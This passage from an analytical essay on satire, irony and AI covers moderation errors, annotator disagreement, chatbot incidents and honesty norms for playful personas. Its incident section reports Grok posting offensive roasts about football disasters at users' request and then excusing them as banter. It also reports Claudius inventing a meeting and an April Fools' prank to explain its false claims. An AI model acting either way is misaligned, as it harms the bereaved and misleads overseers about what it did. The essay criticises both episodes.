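These positions are hard to reconcile unless a satirical post that repeats hateful words doesn't count as hate speech in the first place. The majority took roughly this view of the meme, reading it as the user's attempt to condemn the statements by attributing them to the Turkish government.

The Oversight Board recommended publishing the exception and told Facebook to give moderators enough time to consult local staff about possible satire. Facebook agreed to explain in its public rules how it considers satire, according to The Daily Star's *Facebook will update community standards to clarify its stance on satire*. In a later decision, the Board noted that Meta had reported carrying out only part of the recommendation on reviewing satire.

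### Later decisions on satire

Meta continued to remove satire and leave up hateful content by mistake. In 2024 it removed a made-up thread that showed Elon Musk reacting to an offensive post, then reversed its decision when the Oversight Board raised the case. The Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) criticizes the company's ability to identify satire. The same year, Meta left up a video of antisemitic, racist, homophobic and transphobic memes set to German music. It later admitted that this was also a mistake, according to the Board's *Hateful memes video montage* (2024).

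A Facebook user put the faces of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz on a poster for the film *Dumb and Dumber* that shows the characters pinching each other's nipples. Facebook removed the image as a "derogatory sexualized" picture, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta Oversight Board greenlights 'satirical' image of Harris-Walz removed by platform*. The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) calls it a commonplace satirical image that anyone would instantly recognize as satire, and warns that removing such posts can suppress criticism of politicians during an election. The image on its own fit the rule against sexualized pictures, but the user posted it as political satire.

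A 2026 case resembles the hateful sarcasm in the Turkish posts. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) describes an apparently AI-generated video in which a Labour politician welcomes refugees even if they commit rape, on the grounds that white people do too. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician* calls the remarks sarcastic. Meta had left the video up, but the Oversight Board ruled that it contained hate speech against refugees and had to come down, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

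The video exaggerates a politician's supposed views, as satire often does. But its joke works only if viewers accept the link between refugees and rape, whereas viewers of the two-buttons meme don't have to believe anything bad about Armenians. A useful test is to ask what an audience has to accept to find a joke funny, though the Board did not state this test in the meme case.

People can also hide hate in symbols that have nothing to do with satire. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes the Oversight Board's February *Multiple Case Decision* on monkey emojis used to abuse Black people. The decision recommends that Meta audit the training data of its automated systems and keep adding examples of content with emojis. New data can teach a classifier that a particular emoji is often an insult, but the two-buttons meme shows why a longer list of suspicious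 symbols isn't enough to judge satire.

### What counts as a correct label?

The Board commissioned research on the political background of the meme and received 23 public comments, but its members still disagreed about what the user meant. Annotators who label hundreds of posts have much less information about each one. Their disagreements make a classifier's errors harder to interpret, because no classifier can match every annotator's label when the labels conflict.

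The Turkish annotators' alpha values give a rough idea of the size of this problem. If their first labels were about as evenly split as the final ones, any two annotators disagreed about hate on roughly 12 percent of the posts and about sarcasm on 17 percent. The disagreements about hate were probably more common on sarcastic posts, but even if they all occurred there, two annotators would have disagreed about hate on about 29 percent of the sarcastic posts. GPT-4.1 was wrong on 38 percent of those posts, and the other five systems on 37 to 46 percent. Human disagreement could therefore explain some of the systems' errors, but probably not all.

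Discussion among annotators produces a single label for each post but can hide uncertainty. Two of the three annotators had designed the test, and the third came from the same laboratory. Native speakers with other political views might have agreed on different labels, particularly for criticism of refugees or Israel.

Other collections have similar problems. Hartmann and colleagues used only posts on which at least three annotators had agreed, but when they reread the services' apparent errors, they disputed some of the labels. They considered 7 to 12 percent of the apparent misses not hateful, and 2 to 13 percent of the apparent false positives hateful. They were unsure about another 9 to 18 percent, although this includes errors whose cause they couldn't identify.

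People may disagree about a sarcastic post because they interpret it differently or because they apply different norms. A disagreement about interpretation has a right answer in principle, which is what the writer meant, and more information could reveal it. A disagreement about norms may remain even when everyone knows what the writer meant. For example, two people can agree that the pastry joke mocks a prejudiced man and still disagree about whether a local newspaper should let readers repeat the prejudice in its comments. A platform can settle this by choosing a rule, but it shouldn't treat the result as a fact about the post.

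Researchers could therefore ask annotators separately what the writer meant and whether the post is acceptable. They could keep each person's answers and report errors on the posts where everyone agreed as a separate figure. Shukla and colleagues did something similar with SBIC. When they counted a post as hateful only if all its annotators had found it offensive, AutoMod caught 19 percent of the hateful posts, so doubtful cases do not explain its poor score. It caught an even smaller share when they included posts that had divided the annotators.

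### Would the thread and the speaker's history help?

A moderator who is unsure about a post can read the rest of the discussion or its author's other posts. The audits gave the systems very little of this information. The trained classifiers in SarcasTraps received the post and the discussion's title, but not the other entries. Metin and Keküllüoğlu note that such titles have helped models detect sarcasm on the same site, and suggest testing whether seeing more of the discussion would help models detect sarcastic hate.

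The Twitch audit included a small test of context. Shukla and colleagues sent 100 hateful messages, of which AutoMod blocked 35. They then mixed in 100 harmless messages, and AutoMod blocked the same 35. They conclude that AutoMod doesn't consider the conversation. This is probably right, but the added messages were unrelated, so even a careful reader would have had no reason to decide differently.

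Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which information about the sender or the surrounding discussion improved hate detection. Newer language models should be better than small classifiers at using a long thread. But GPT-4.1, the most capable system in SarcasTraps, is well over a year old and did not get the thread or the writer's history, so its results don't show what a current model could do with them.

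In *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025) trained a small model to recognize sarcastic Reddit comments, together with the comments they replied to, before training it on hate speech. On a mixed set of hateful and harmless comments, the sarcasm training raised recall by 9.7 percent, so the model caught more hate. On implicit hate alone, precision improved but recall fell by 7.4 percent, so the model raised fewer false alarms but missed more hate. Learning the usual patterns of sarcasm apparently made the model less likely to flag implicit hate, but those patterns did not establish what a particular writer meant.

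A better test would keep the post the same and change only its context. "Wonderful, more northerners" could come from someone who has complained about northerners for months, or from a northerner whose cousins are coming to stay. A system that understood the remark should usually flag it in the first case but not in the second. If it gave the same answer both times, it wouldn't be using the context, even if it did well on isolated posts.

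Using a writer's history to judge a post also creates new problems. Models tend to infer malice from a speaker's identity, as Kim and colleagues found with jokes about disability and race, and a profile gives them more information about identity. A platform would also have to search people's old posts to judge new ones, which many users would reasonably dislike. And the post may be shared outside its thread. Someone who sees a screenshot of the cousins joke without the family conversation will read it as an insult, so a decision that was right in the thread can be wrong elsewhere.

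Asking the writer is less intrusive. In the two-buttons case, the Oversight Board recommended letting users state in an appeal that a post is satire, and prioritizing these appeals for human review. This avoids part of the majority's objection to compulsory labels, because the writer explains the joke to a reviewer without spoiling it for the audience. Anyone can claim to have been joking, so the reviewer still has to check the explanation against the post and the thread. But the explanation gives the reviewer a specific interpretation to test, which neither the original moderators nor the classifiers in these audits had.

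## Incidents with deployed chatbots

The moderation audits used posts that researchers had chosen and labeled, so they could count errors. An incident report describes what a system did in real use, often in a situation that testers hadn't anticipated. It can show that a failure happens outside the laboratory, and a company's own account may identify the cause. But incident reports can't show how often a failure happens, because people mostly share the strangest and most offensive answers.

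Collecting many reports doesn't solve this problem. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Two of its entries, *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) and *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies*, seem to cover the same few days in March 2026, so a count of entries would include one episode twice. An AI system wrote the explanations in both. The football entry attributes the episode partly to a malfunction, although the chatbot may have been working much as its developer intended.

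### Grok's football roasts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X, the social network Musk also owns. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* describes a growing trend on X in early March 2026 of asking Grok for unrestrained, "vulgar" comments.

Several of these requests concerned dead football supporters and players. One user wanted a post about Liverpool fans and the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, a stadium crush that killed 97 of them. Another asked for a roast of Diogo Jota and called him his brother's killer. Jota, a Liverpool forward, had died with his brother in a car crash eight months earlier. In *Liverpool and Manchester United make complaints to X*, Ilsley describes a third user who told Grok to really try to offend Manchester United supporters. Grok responded with a post about the 1958 Munich air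 disaster, which killed 23 people, including eight of the club's players.

At users' request, Grok blamed Liverpool's supporters for Hillsborough and repeated the accusation against Jota. Both clubs complained to X, which removed some of the posts. The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible" and said that the Online Safety Act requires chatbots that let users share content to prevent illegal material. Ofcom, which enforces the act, warned that companies that failed to comply could face enforcement action. It can fine them up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue.

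When users objected, Grok replied that it had written the posts only because people had explicitly asked for vulgar roasts, and that it had not initiated any harm (quoted in Goal's *'Sickening'*). In other replies, which Elliott reports in *Elon Musk's Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend*, Grok argued that the Hillsborough post wasn't hate speech because British law doesn't protect football fans as a group. It acknowledged that prosecutors had pursued fans for chants mocking the disaster, but called its own post exaggerated banter in a "different context."

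These replies are weak evidence of why Grok wrote the posts, since a chatbot can produce a plausible excuse without access to the cause. But they suggest that it had the relevant knowledge, because it could cite the legal definition of hate speech and discuss the prosecutions. It presumably also had access to the widely published facts about Hillsborough, and it understood what the requesters wanted. The main failure was one of norms, because Grok judged the posts by whether the person asking would enjoy them, even though everyone on X could read them.

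In McGraw and Warren's terms, a rival fan may find such a post benign because he cares little about the norm it breaks and feels distant from the deaths. Neither reason applies to the bereaved families, who also, unlike the target of a traditional roast, had not agreed to take part.

The context also made the posts more misleading than ordinary banter. A roast usually exaggerates something its audience already knows, so nobody mistakes the insults for news. But the police initially blamed Liverpool's supporters, and the families campaigned for decades to correct this. In 2016 new inquests returned verdicts of unlawful killing. A reader who didn't know this history could take Grok's post for a crude statement of fact. Ian Byrne, a Liverpool MP who was at Hillsborough that day, complained that Grok allowed the lies to continue "in an industrial form."

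### Who is responsible for a requested joke?

Reason's *Users Made Grok Post Offensive Soccer Jokes* (2026) takes a position close to Grok's. It argues that Grok is merely a tool, that it makes no sense to hold X or Musk responsible for what users ask of it, and that users should be free to post tasteless jokes. The users deserve much of the blame, and the last point is a reasonable objection to punishing them. But unlike a word processor, Grok composes the insult and publishes it from its own account. It can also refuse instructions, as Grok 4 did with some of the jokes that Kim and colleagues requested.

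X did not adopt Grok's defense either. At a hearing in the British Parliament on March 9, the company's representative, Wifredo Fernández, called some of the responses unacceptable (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He said that X had acted against the posts under its policies and that engineers were investigating. In a letter the following month, he confirmed that posts by the Grok account must obey the same rules as any other content on X (Fernández, *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing*, 2026).

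The letter also describes xAI's safeguards, which include instructions to decline requests that show an intent to cause serious harm. Wanting to annoy rival fans may not seem like such an intent, which could be why Grok fulfilled the requests. Or xAI may have chosen to allow them. Social Media Today attributes the posts to Grok's "unhinged mode," which lets users request vulgar roasts of anyone. Sky Sports noticed that some later requests for "vulgar" comments got no response, which may mean xAI had blocked certain words. That would stop this particular trend but wouldn't help Grok recognize the same request in politer language.

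The legal position of the football posts remains unclear, and Ofcom doesn't seem to have ruled on them. Ofcom already had an open investigation into X, but its announcement shows that the case concerned sexual images made with Grok. Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that in February Ofcom found xAI itself to be outside its jurisdiction in that case, and that in October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and users' complaints. A decision that the football posts were legal wouldn't make them acceptable to the families.

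### The instructions behind the posts of July 2025

Eight months before the football posts, Grok praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, as ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* reports. In this case xAI published a technical explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update had mistakenly restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

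xAI looked for the cause by running experiments on the instructions, including removing parts of them. Its explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces, blames three passages. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct." Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI found that these instructions led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values, and to reinforce whatever the earlier posts in a thread had expressed, including hate speech.

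Grok apparently matched the tone of the conversation, which is normally good advice for being funny, without judging whether it should. It agreed with the hateful opinions it echoed, whereas an ironist, as Sperber and Wilson describe, echoes an opinion to mock it. More context would have made this worse, since each hateful post in the thread gave Grok more to imitate.

The two episodes differ in how much xAI contributed. In July, xAI's instructions pushed Grok toward offensive replies, even when users hadn't asked for them as directly as in March. In March, users asked openly, and xAI doesn't seem to have published an analysis comparable to the one for July. In both cases, Grok's replies catered too much to users at the expense of the people they were talking about.

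### Jokes in search results

Grok's users knew they were asking for jokes, but AI search assistants have sometimes given jokes to people who wanted facts. The best-known cases followed the May 2024 launch across the United States of Google's AI Overviews, summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. In one Overview, a reporter read that eating the right rocks could be healthy because they contain minerals. Fortune (2024) traced this advice to an article in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Another Overview included advice to add glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese would stay on.

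Google explained both errors in *AI Overviews*, its account from that month. Almost nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before, and hardly any websites discussed the question seriously. One of the few pages on the subject was the satirical article, which a geological software company had republished on its site, and the system summarized it faithfully. The glue advice came from a discussion forum, and 9to5Google identified the source as a Reddit comment about ten years old.

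Google also said that people circulated a very large number of fake screenshots, including answers about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant that never appeared. Any estimate of the error rate based on counting screenshots would therefore have included some fakes.

The language model's general knowledge probably included the fact that people can't eat rocks. Google had designed Overviews to show only information that top web results supported, so the system may have relied on the article even where it contradicted that knowledge. The system failed to infer the writer's intention. On *The Onion*'s site, readers can tell from the newspaper's name that an article is satire. Once the article appeared on a geology company's site, readers had to recognize the joke from its absurdity, which most people could easily do.

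9to5Google reports that Overviews went on recommending glue by drawing on news articles about the original mistake. Those articles quoted the advice to ridicule it, but the system repeated it as a recommendation. Several moderation filters made a similar mistake when they flagged people who quoted hate speech to object to it.

Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical searches, limited how much satire and humor Overviews could draw on, and restricted the use of forum posts for advice. These changes could prevent many errors without making the model any better at understanding jokes, because they reduce how often it has to recognize satire. They work less well when the filter misses a source.

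The Decoder reports that Google's AI presented "Kyloren syndrome" as medical fact. The disease came from a parody scientific paper and was apparently named after a *Star Wars* villain. ChatGPT's search feature noted that the paper was a parody. This is only one question, but it shows that a search assistant could recognize the joke from the available text.

### Monsters, fans and planted hoaxes

The problem persisted in June 2026. The Next Web's *Google's AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) describes an investigation by the news site Futurism, which found at least 20 cases of Overviews presenting entries from the SCP Foundation as real. The SCP Foundation is a collaborative fiction project whose writers describe invented monsters and strange objects in the style of dry research files. One Overview described a human head that crawls along the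 seabed like a crab and offered "official" records to read.

The strangest case involved a fictional toaster that makes people refer to it in the first person, and the Overview answered as the toaster. This fits the story's joke, which could mean that the model understood the joke and played along, or that it only copied the page's style. Either way, the answer omitted that the story is fiction, which an uninformed reader needed to know and which the project's website states plainly.

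A search assistant has to infer what the searcher knows as well as what the writer meant. Most people who search for an SCP code already know that it is fiction, and a fan might enjoy an answer that stays in character. But a child who has seen a frightening video clip could type the same words. The system can't tell the two apart from the search alone, so its answer should state that the monster is invented, which would barely reduce the fan's enjoyment. When the website Digital Trends repeated some of the searches, a few answers labeled the monsters fictional, so Google may have fixed part of the problem.

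Planted hoaxes test whether a chatbot checks the reliability of its sources, not whether it understands humor, though people sometimes group them with these cases. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes a case in which both chatbots repeated false claims after a journalist published them on a made-up blog. A satirist wants readers to see through the text, so a system that takes it literally has misunderstood the writer. The journalist wanted the chatbots to believe the blog, so they interpreted it as intended, but they should have checked whether it was reliable.

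These cases don't show how often search assistants mistake jokes for facts. In 2024 Google reported finding a policy violation in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview, but it was looking for harmful or obscene content, so ordinary factual errors might not have counted. A test by the AI startup Oumi for *The New York Times* is a better measure. It found Overviews accurate about 90 percent of the time, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Google handles over five trillion searches a year, so a 10 percent error rate would mean about 57 million wrong answers an hour if every search produced an Overview. Many searches don't, and the 10 percent includes errors of every kind, not only jokes mistaken for facts.

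Zoe Darmé, a Google director, told British MPs in March that Overviews were "definitely better" at giving accurate information than a year earlier (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Her claim is consistent with the SCP cases, because a system can become more accurate on average and still handle one kind of fiction badly.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's models developed a much less harmful habit, but its cause is easier to trace. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, they increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes the company's investigation.

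Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. These figures don't show how common the words were, and the company wasn't especially worried at first. After a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at which users were getting responses that mentioned goblins.

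Many of them had selected "Nerdy," one of several personas that ChatGPT offered. Its instructions described a playful and wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language." Nerdy responses made up only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin." They therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as those without the persona ((66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5)).

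The Nerdy style's instructions didn't mention goblins, so OpenAI examined how it had trained the model to follow them. It had encouraged the style with a reward signal, a score that training uses to make some outputs more likely than others. OpenAI compared answers to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin." In 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher. If the words had made no difference, the figure should have been closer to 50 percent. The figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, but even a small advantage can matter when training applies it many times.

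This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not those elsewhere, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. The company therefore tracked creature words during training, both with and without the instructions. The frequency of these words rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, though presumably from a much lower level without the instructions.

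OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread the habit in this way:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature.
3. The model begins to produce more answers with creatures.
4. Some of these answers go into the examples that the model, or a later one, learns to imitate.
5. The model becomes still more likely to mention creatures.

A search of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 supported this account. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs also appeared, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

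OpenAI retired the Nerdy persona in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. The company also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy persona. For Codex, its coding assistant, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins.

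The models' overuse of goblin metaphors was a failure of training incentives. The developers wanted playfulness, but the reward partly measured something that often accompanied it. The models knew what goblins are and used them in sensible metaphors. A reward that scores one answer at a time also can't easily detect when repetition has made a joke tiresome. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" could be charming, and a user seeing one for the first time might agree. ChatGPT's 25 favorite jokes likewise became tiresome with repetition.

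The investigation shows that a style can spread beyond the persona in which training rewarded it. It doesn't show that dishonesty spreads the same way, or that the Nerdy persona was dishonest, since nobody takes a mention of a goblin in their code literally.

The goblin habit was also harder to remove than the cause of Grok's posts in July 2025. xAI traced those posts to instructions, which a company can change immediately. A habit learned in training can remain after the instructions that first produced it are gone.

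### A shopkeeper's April Fools' story

In the last case, from 2025, Anthropic had a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, helped with the experiment. Claudius made an unprompted false claim and later referred to a joke that no one had played.

On March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, though no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. It also said that it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon, to sign the original contract in person.

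The next morning, Claudius promised to deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then made a record of a meeting that never happened, in which the company's security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fools' joke. Nobody had planned such a joke. After giving this explanation, Claudius stopped claiming to be a person.

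The explanation draws on a real norm, since people forgive false claims on April 1 when someone reveals that they were a joke. Claudius knew the custom and the date, but its claims had begun the day before, and the supposed pranksters knew nothing about the prank. An April Fools' joke requires someone to intend it, and others can then learn that it was a joke. In this case nobody had intended a joke, and Claudius and the supposed pranksters had no shared understanding that there was one.

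The main failure was therefore in Claudius's knowledge of what it was and what had happened. Its social knowledge may even have made the account more convincing by supplying an excuse that people recognize. A person who says "I was only joking" after an embarrassing mistake may be doing something similar, but usually knows whether it's true. The episode is weak evidence of deliberate deception because it doesn't establish whether Claudius internally represented its story as false while telling it.

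Like the other incidents, this one doesn't show how often such failures occur. Anthropic was running one experiment with one shop, and has since moved to newer models. Its December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), describes the identity crisis and another problem that may be more relevant to humor. Mischievous employees had goaded Claudius into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Claudius may have missed that they were teasing, or recognized it and tried too hard to please them. It could have played along and still protected the shop by charging more for the cubes than it had paid.

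## Whether a playful persona harms honesty or trust

Claudius excused its false claims by blaming an April Fools' joke that nobody had played. A chatbot with a playful persona, meaning a character or tone given to it by instructions or training, often makes false statements as jokes. It might tell a programmer that the bug in their code has moved in and stopped paying rent. This is harmless if the programmer knows it's a joke. Whether jokes also lead people to trust a chatbot more than they should is a separate, empirical question.

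### Why an open joke isn't a lie

Philosophers usually define lying in one of two ways. On the older definition, a liar says something they believe is false and intends the listener to believe it. On a newer one, a liar says something they believe is false while vouching for its truth, even if they don't expect to fool anyone. An open joke isn't a lie on either definition, because the joker doesn't want the listener to believe it and isn't vouching for it. Augustine excluded jokes from his discussion of lying in the fourth century because he thought a joker's tone and mood show that he doesn't mean to deceive.

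A chatbot's written reply has no tone of voice, and a new user doesn't know when the chatbot tends to joke. A user who misses a joke may form the same false belief that a lie would have produced. The chatbot hasn't lied on the older definition, which requires intending the listener to believe the falsehood. But joking with someone who is unlikely to notice is careless, and counting on them not to notice is deceptive.

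A reply that mixes jokes with facts creates a different problem, because the reader has to work out which sentences are which. Raskin's account of joke-telling as a separate way of talking works well for a joke with a clear beginning and end, but less well for an explanation of tax law with a quip in every other sentence, where the reader has to keep switching between joking and serious talk.

People also say "only joking" to withdraw something they meant. This can't turn the remark into a joke, because whether it was one depends on how they presented it at the time. If they believed the remark, it was a mistake and not a lie, but "only joking" is then a false statement about what they meant, and they expect the listener to believe it.

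Whether a playful statement is dishonest depends on the speaker's intentions, which are hard to establish for a language model. A more practical test is whether the particular user could tell from the conversation so far that the statement was not a claim.

### A question about a forgotten tablet

Suppose someone who forgot yesterday's blood pressure tablet asks a playful chatbot whether to take two today, and it answers, "Sure, and have a third for luck!" The usual advice is not to double the dose.

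A pharmacist would recognize this as a joke because she knows that the answer contradicts the advice. The person asking can probably tell that the third tablet is a joke but, not knowing the advice, may think the rest is serious and take "sure" as the answer. The fisherman's remark about a productive day worked because his friend had seen the empty bucket, whereas someone who asks a factual question usually lacks the knowledge needed to recognize a joke answer.

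Now suppose the chatbot gives the right answer but adds jokes. It tells the user not to double up, adds that the tablets won't sulk over one missed day, and warns that they don't get along with grapefruit. Grapefruit really does interact with some blood pressure drugs, but next to a line about sulking tablets, the warning sounds like another joke. The user may ignore it, even though every factual claim in the reply is true.

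In a third version, the chatbot mistakenly tells the user to take two tablets. When the user objects, it says it was joking. This is worse than admitting the mistake, because the user loses a good reason to check its next answer.

None of this rules out humor. The chatbot could tell the user to take today's tablet as usual, then add that the missed one isn't the first to spend a night forgotten in its box. The answer comes first, and taking the joke literally couldn't harm the user.

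### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, has a stricter standard of honesty than most people do. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift. So if someone practicing their speech for the church raffle asks whether the Hummer joke works, Claude shouldn't call it hilarious just to be nice.

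Anthropic's honesty rules for Claude apply only to sincere assertions, which it defines as genuine first-person claims that something is true. This excludes performative assertions, which both sides understand are not the speaker's own sincere claims. Anthropic's examples include a persuasive essay, a role the user has asked Claude to play, and a lie the user has asked for. A joke also fits the definition when both sides recognize it as a joke.

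The words "both sides" exclude a joke that the user misses. Such a joke isn't quite a sincere assertion either, because the model isn't genuinely claiming that it is true, so neither definition covers "Sure, and have a third for luck!" The ban on deception doesn't clearly cover it, since Anthropic defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs. Anthropic's rules on harm do cover it. They also generally hold Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do, and a user with a question about tablets didn't ask for a joke.

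Anthropic also allows Claude to answer within a framework that is clear from context. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the user can see that Claude is describing a practice and can ask for its opinion. The same permission covers describing a fictional monster in the style of the story. It doesn't apply when the reader doesn't know that there is a story, as the search results about the SCP Foundation showed.

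Companies that build products on Claude can give it a persona with its own name and personality, but they can't have it provide false information that could deceive users, or claim to be human when someone "directly and sincerely" asks. With a playful persona, Claude therefore has to work out whether the user is joking or sincere. If a user jokes that the chatbot must be human because it complains about Mondays, Claude can presumably joke back, but it has to give a straight answer if the user really wants to know.

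OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI reorganized it around five values, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms.

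The revision of OpenAI's Model Spec removed most of the detailed rules on style. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences, presumably including how much a model jokes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects to some of the cuts. Being curious and loving humanity had each been the subject of whole sections, and he doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style.

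An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec made "Do not lie" a user-level rule, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Users can explicitly override such rules, so someone could ask for a false statement as part of a game. In another earlier version, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that customization should never override anything ranked above a "guideline," the weakest kind of rule. If the rule against lying kept its rank, a playful persona alone couldn't have excused a lie. But OpenAI only encouraged outside developers to follow this principle, whereas Anthropic's limits on personas bind the companies that use Claude.

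The two companies would probably agree about the tablets. Anthropic's rules on harm count against the joking answer, and so do the professional norms in OpenAI's, since a pharmacist may joke with customers but must still tell them the dose. The companies differ more in how they reach that answer. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's values as rules for action and contrasts them with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Humor is hard to regulate by rule, as Facebook found when it dropped its exception for humor, which is a reason to rely on judgment. A useful first step in that judgment, based on Anthropic's definition, is to consider whether the user knows that the answer is a joke.

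Giving users the funny assistant they asked for doesn't settle whether its playfulness harms honesty or trust, because they know that some sentences will be jokes but not which ones.

Mowshowitz describes his own, stricter rule for honesty in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. He allows himself a false statement for a good joke only if it is harmless and he clears it up within a few minutes. A chatbot following this rule would have to clear up the joke in the same reply, because the user may close the window or paste the reply into a message to someone else.

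These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, not how the models do behave. According to KIberblick, OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec."

### Irony from a machine

A joke is open only if the listener recognizes it, and people may recognize jokes less readily when they think a machine wrote them. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, tested this with 59 young Mandarin speakers. The researchers told 30 participants that they would read short dialogues between two people, and told the other 29 that the dialogues would be between a person and an AI companion. Both groups read the same dialogues, which the researchers had written.

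In one ironic dialogue, the first speaker mentions eating fried chicken all day, and the second replies, "You ate so healthily!" The literal version changes only the food, from fried chicken to salad. Each participant read 40 ironic and 40 literal dialogues, mixed with 80 neutral ones, while scalp electrodes recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG).

Afterward, participants reread the dialogues and said whether each reply matched what the first speaker had said. If it didn't, they chose a reason: irony, a misunderstanding, politeness or something else. The table shows how often they chose the first two for the ironic dialogues, calculated from the published counts. It also shows how much stronger the brain's response was to ironic replies than to literal ones, in microvolts:

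| | Reply from a person | Reply from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Called it irony | 70% | 55% |
| Called it a misunderstanding | 15% | 39% |
| Extra early response (P200) | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Extra late response (P600) | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Participants were more than twice as likely to treat irony as a mistake when it came from the AI. They still called the AI's replies ironic more often than not, so Rao and colleagues conclude that people only partly treat an AI as a speaker with intentions. Among the replies participants called ironic, the split between sarcastic and humorous was about the same for both speakers.

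The P200 appears about a fifth of a second after a word and seems to reflect the first sign that something doesn't fit. The P600 starts around half a second after, and researchers link it to rejecting the literal meaning and finding the intended one. Both differences were smaller for the AI. A response between the two, at 300 to 450 milliseconds, increased about equally for both speakers.

Participants also rated how sincere and trustworthy AI in general seemed. In the AI group, irony had less effect on the P200 and P600 of people who considered AI more sincere, and less effect on the middle response and P600 of people who considered AI more trustworthy. Rao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people with a better opinion of AI needed less effort to understand its irony.

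That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the first one. The researchers took the smaller P600 in the AI group as a whole, compared with the human group, to mean that people were less inclined to look for an intention. But they took the smaller P600 in trusting participants, compared with suspicious ones, to mean that the irony was easier to get. Either could be true, but a smaller P600 alone can't distinguish someone who got the joke easily from someone who didn't look for one. It would help to check whether the trusting participants also called more of the AI's replies ironic.

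The brain results are also less certain than their tiny p-values suggest. The main analyses treated readings from 62 electrodes as separate observations, which gave the tests of sincerity about 131,000 degrees of freedom, although the ratings came from only 29 people. The participants' judgments of irony are stronger evidence, but they might reflect the order of the tasks. The AI group rated AI's honesty and sincerity before reading the dialogues, while the other group did so afterward. Being asked whether AI is "artificial" or "genuine" could make people more suspicious of its compliments.

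People may respond differently to other kinds of humor. Rao and colleagues cite an EEG study of puns in which an AI's jokes produced a weaker response at first but a stronger one later, perhaps because people expected little and were pleasantly surprised. They also cite research in which people rated an older AI system's irony as just as ironic and intentional as a person's. Unlike irony, a pun doesn't require the reader to decide what the speaker intended.

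Participants who called the AI's reply a misunderstanding could see the fried chicken, so the reply didn't deceive them. They concluded that the AI had made an error. In such cases, irony makes a chatbot look less competent than it is, and users may trust it too little. The user with the forgotten tablet can't see the contradiction, so they may believe the answer and trust the chatbot too much.

### Warmth and flattery are not playfulness

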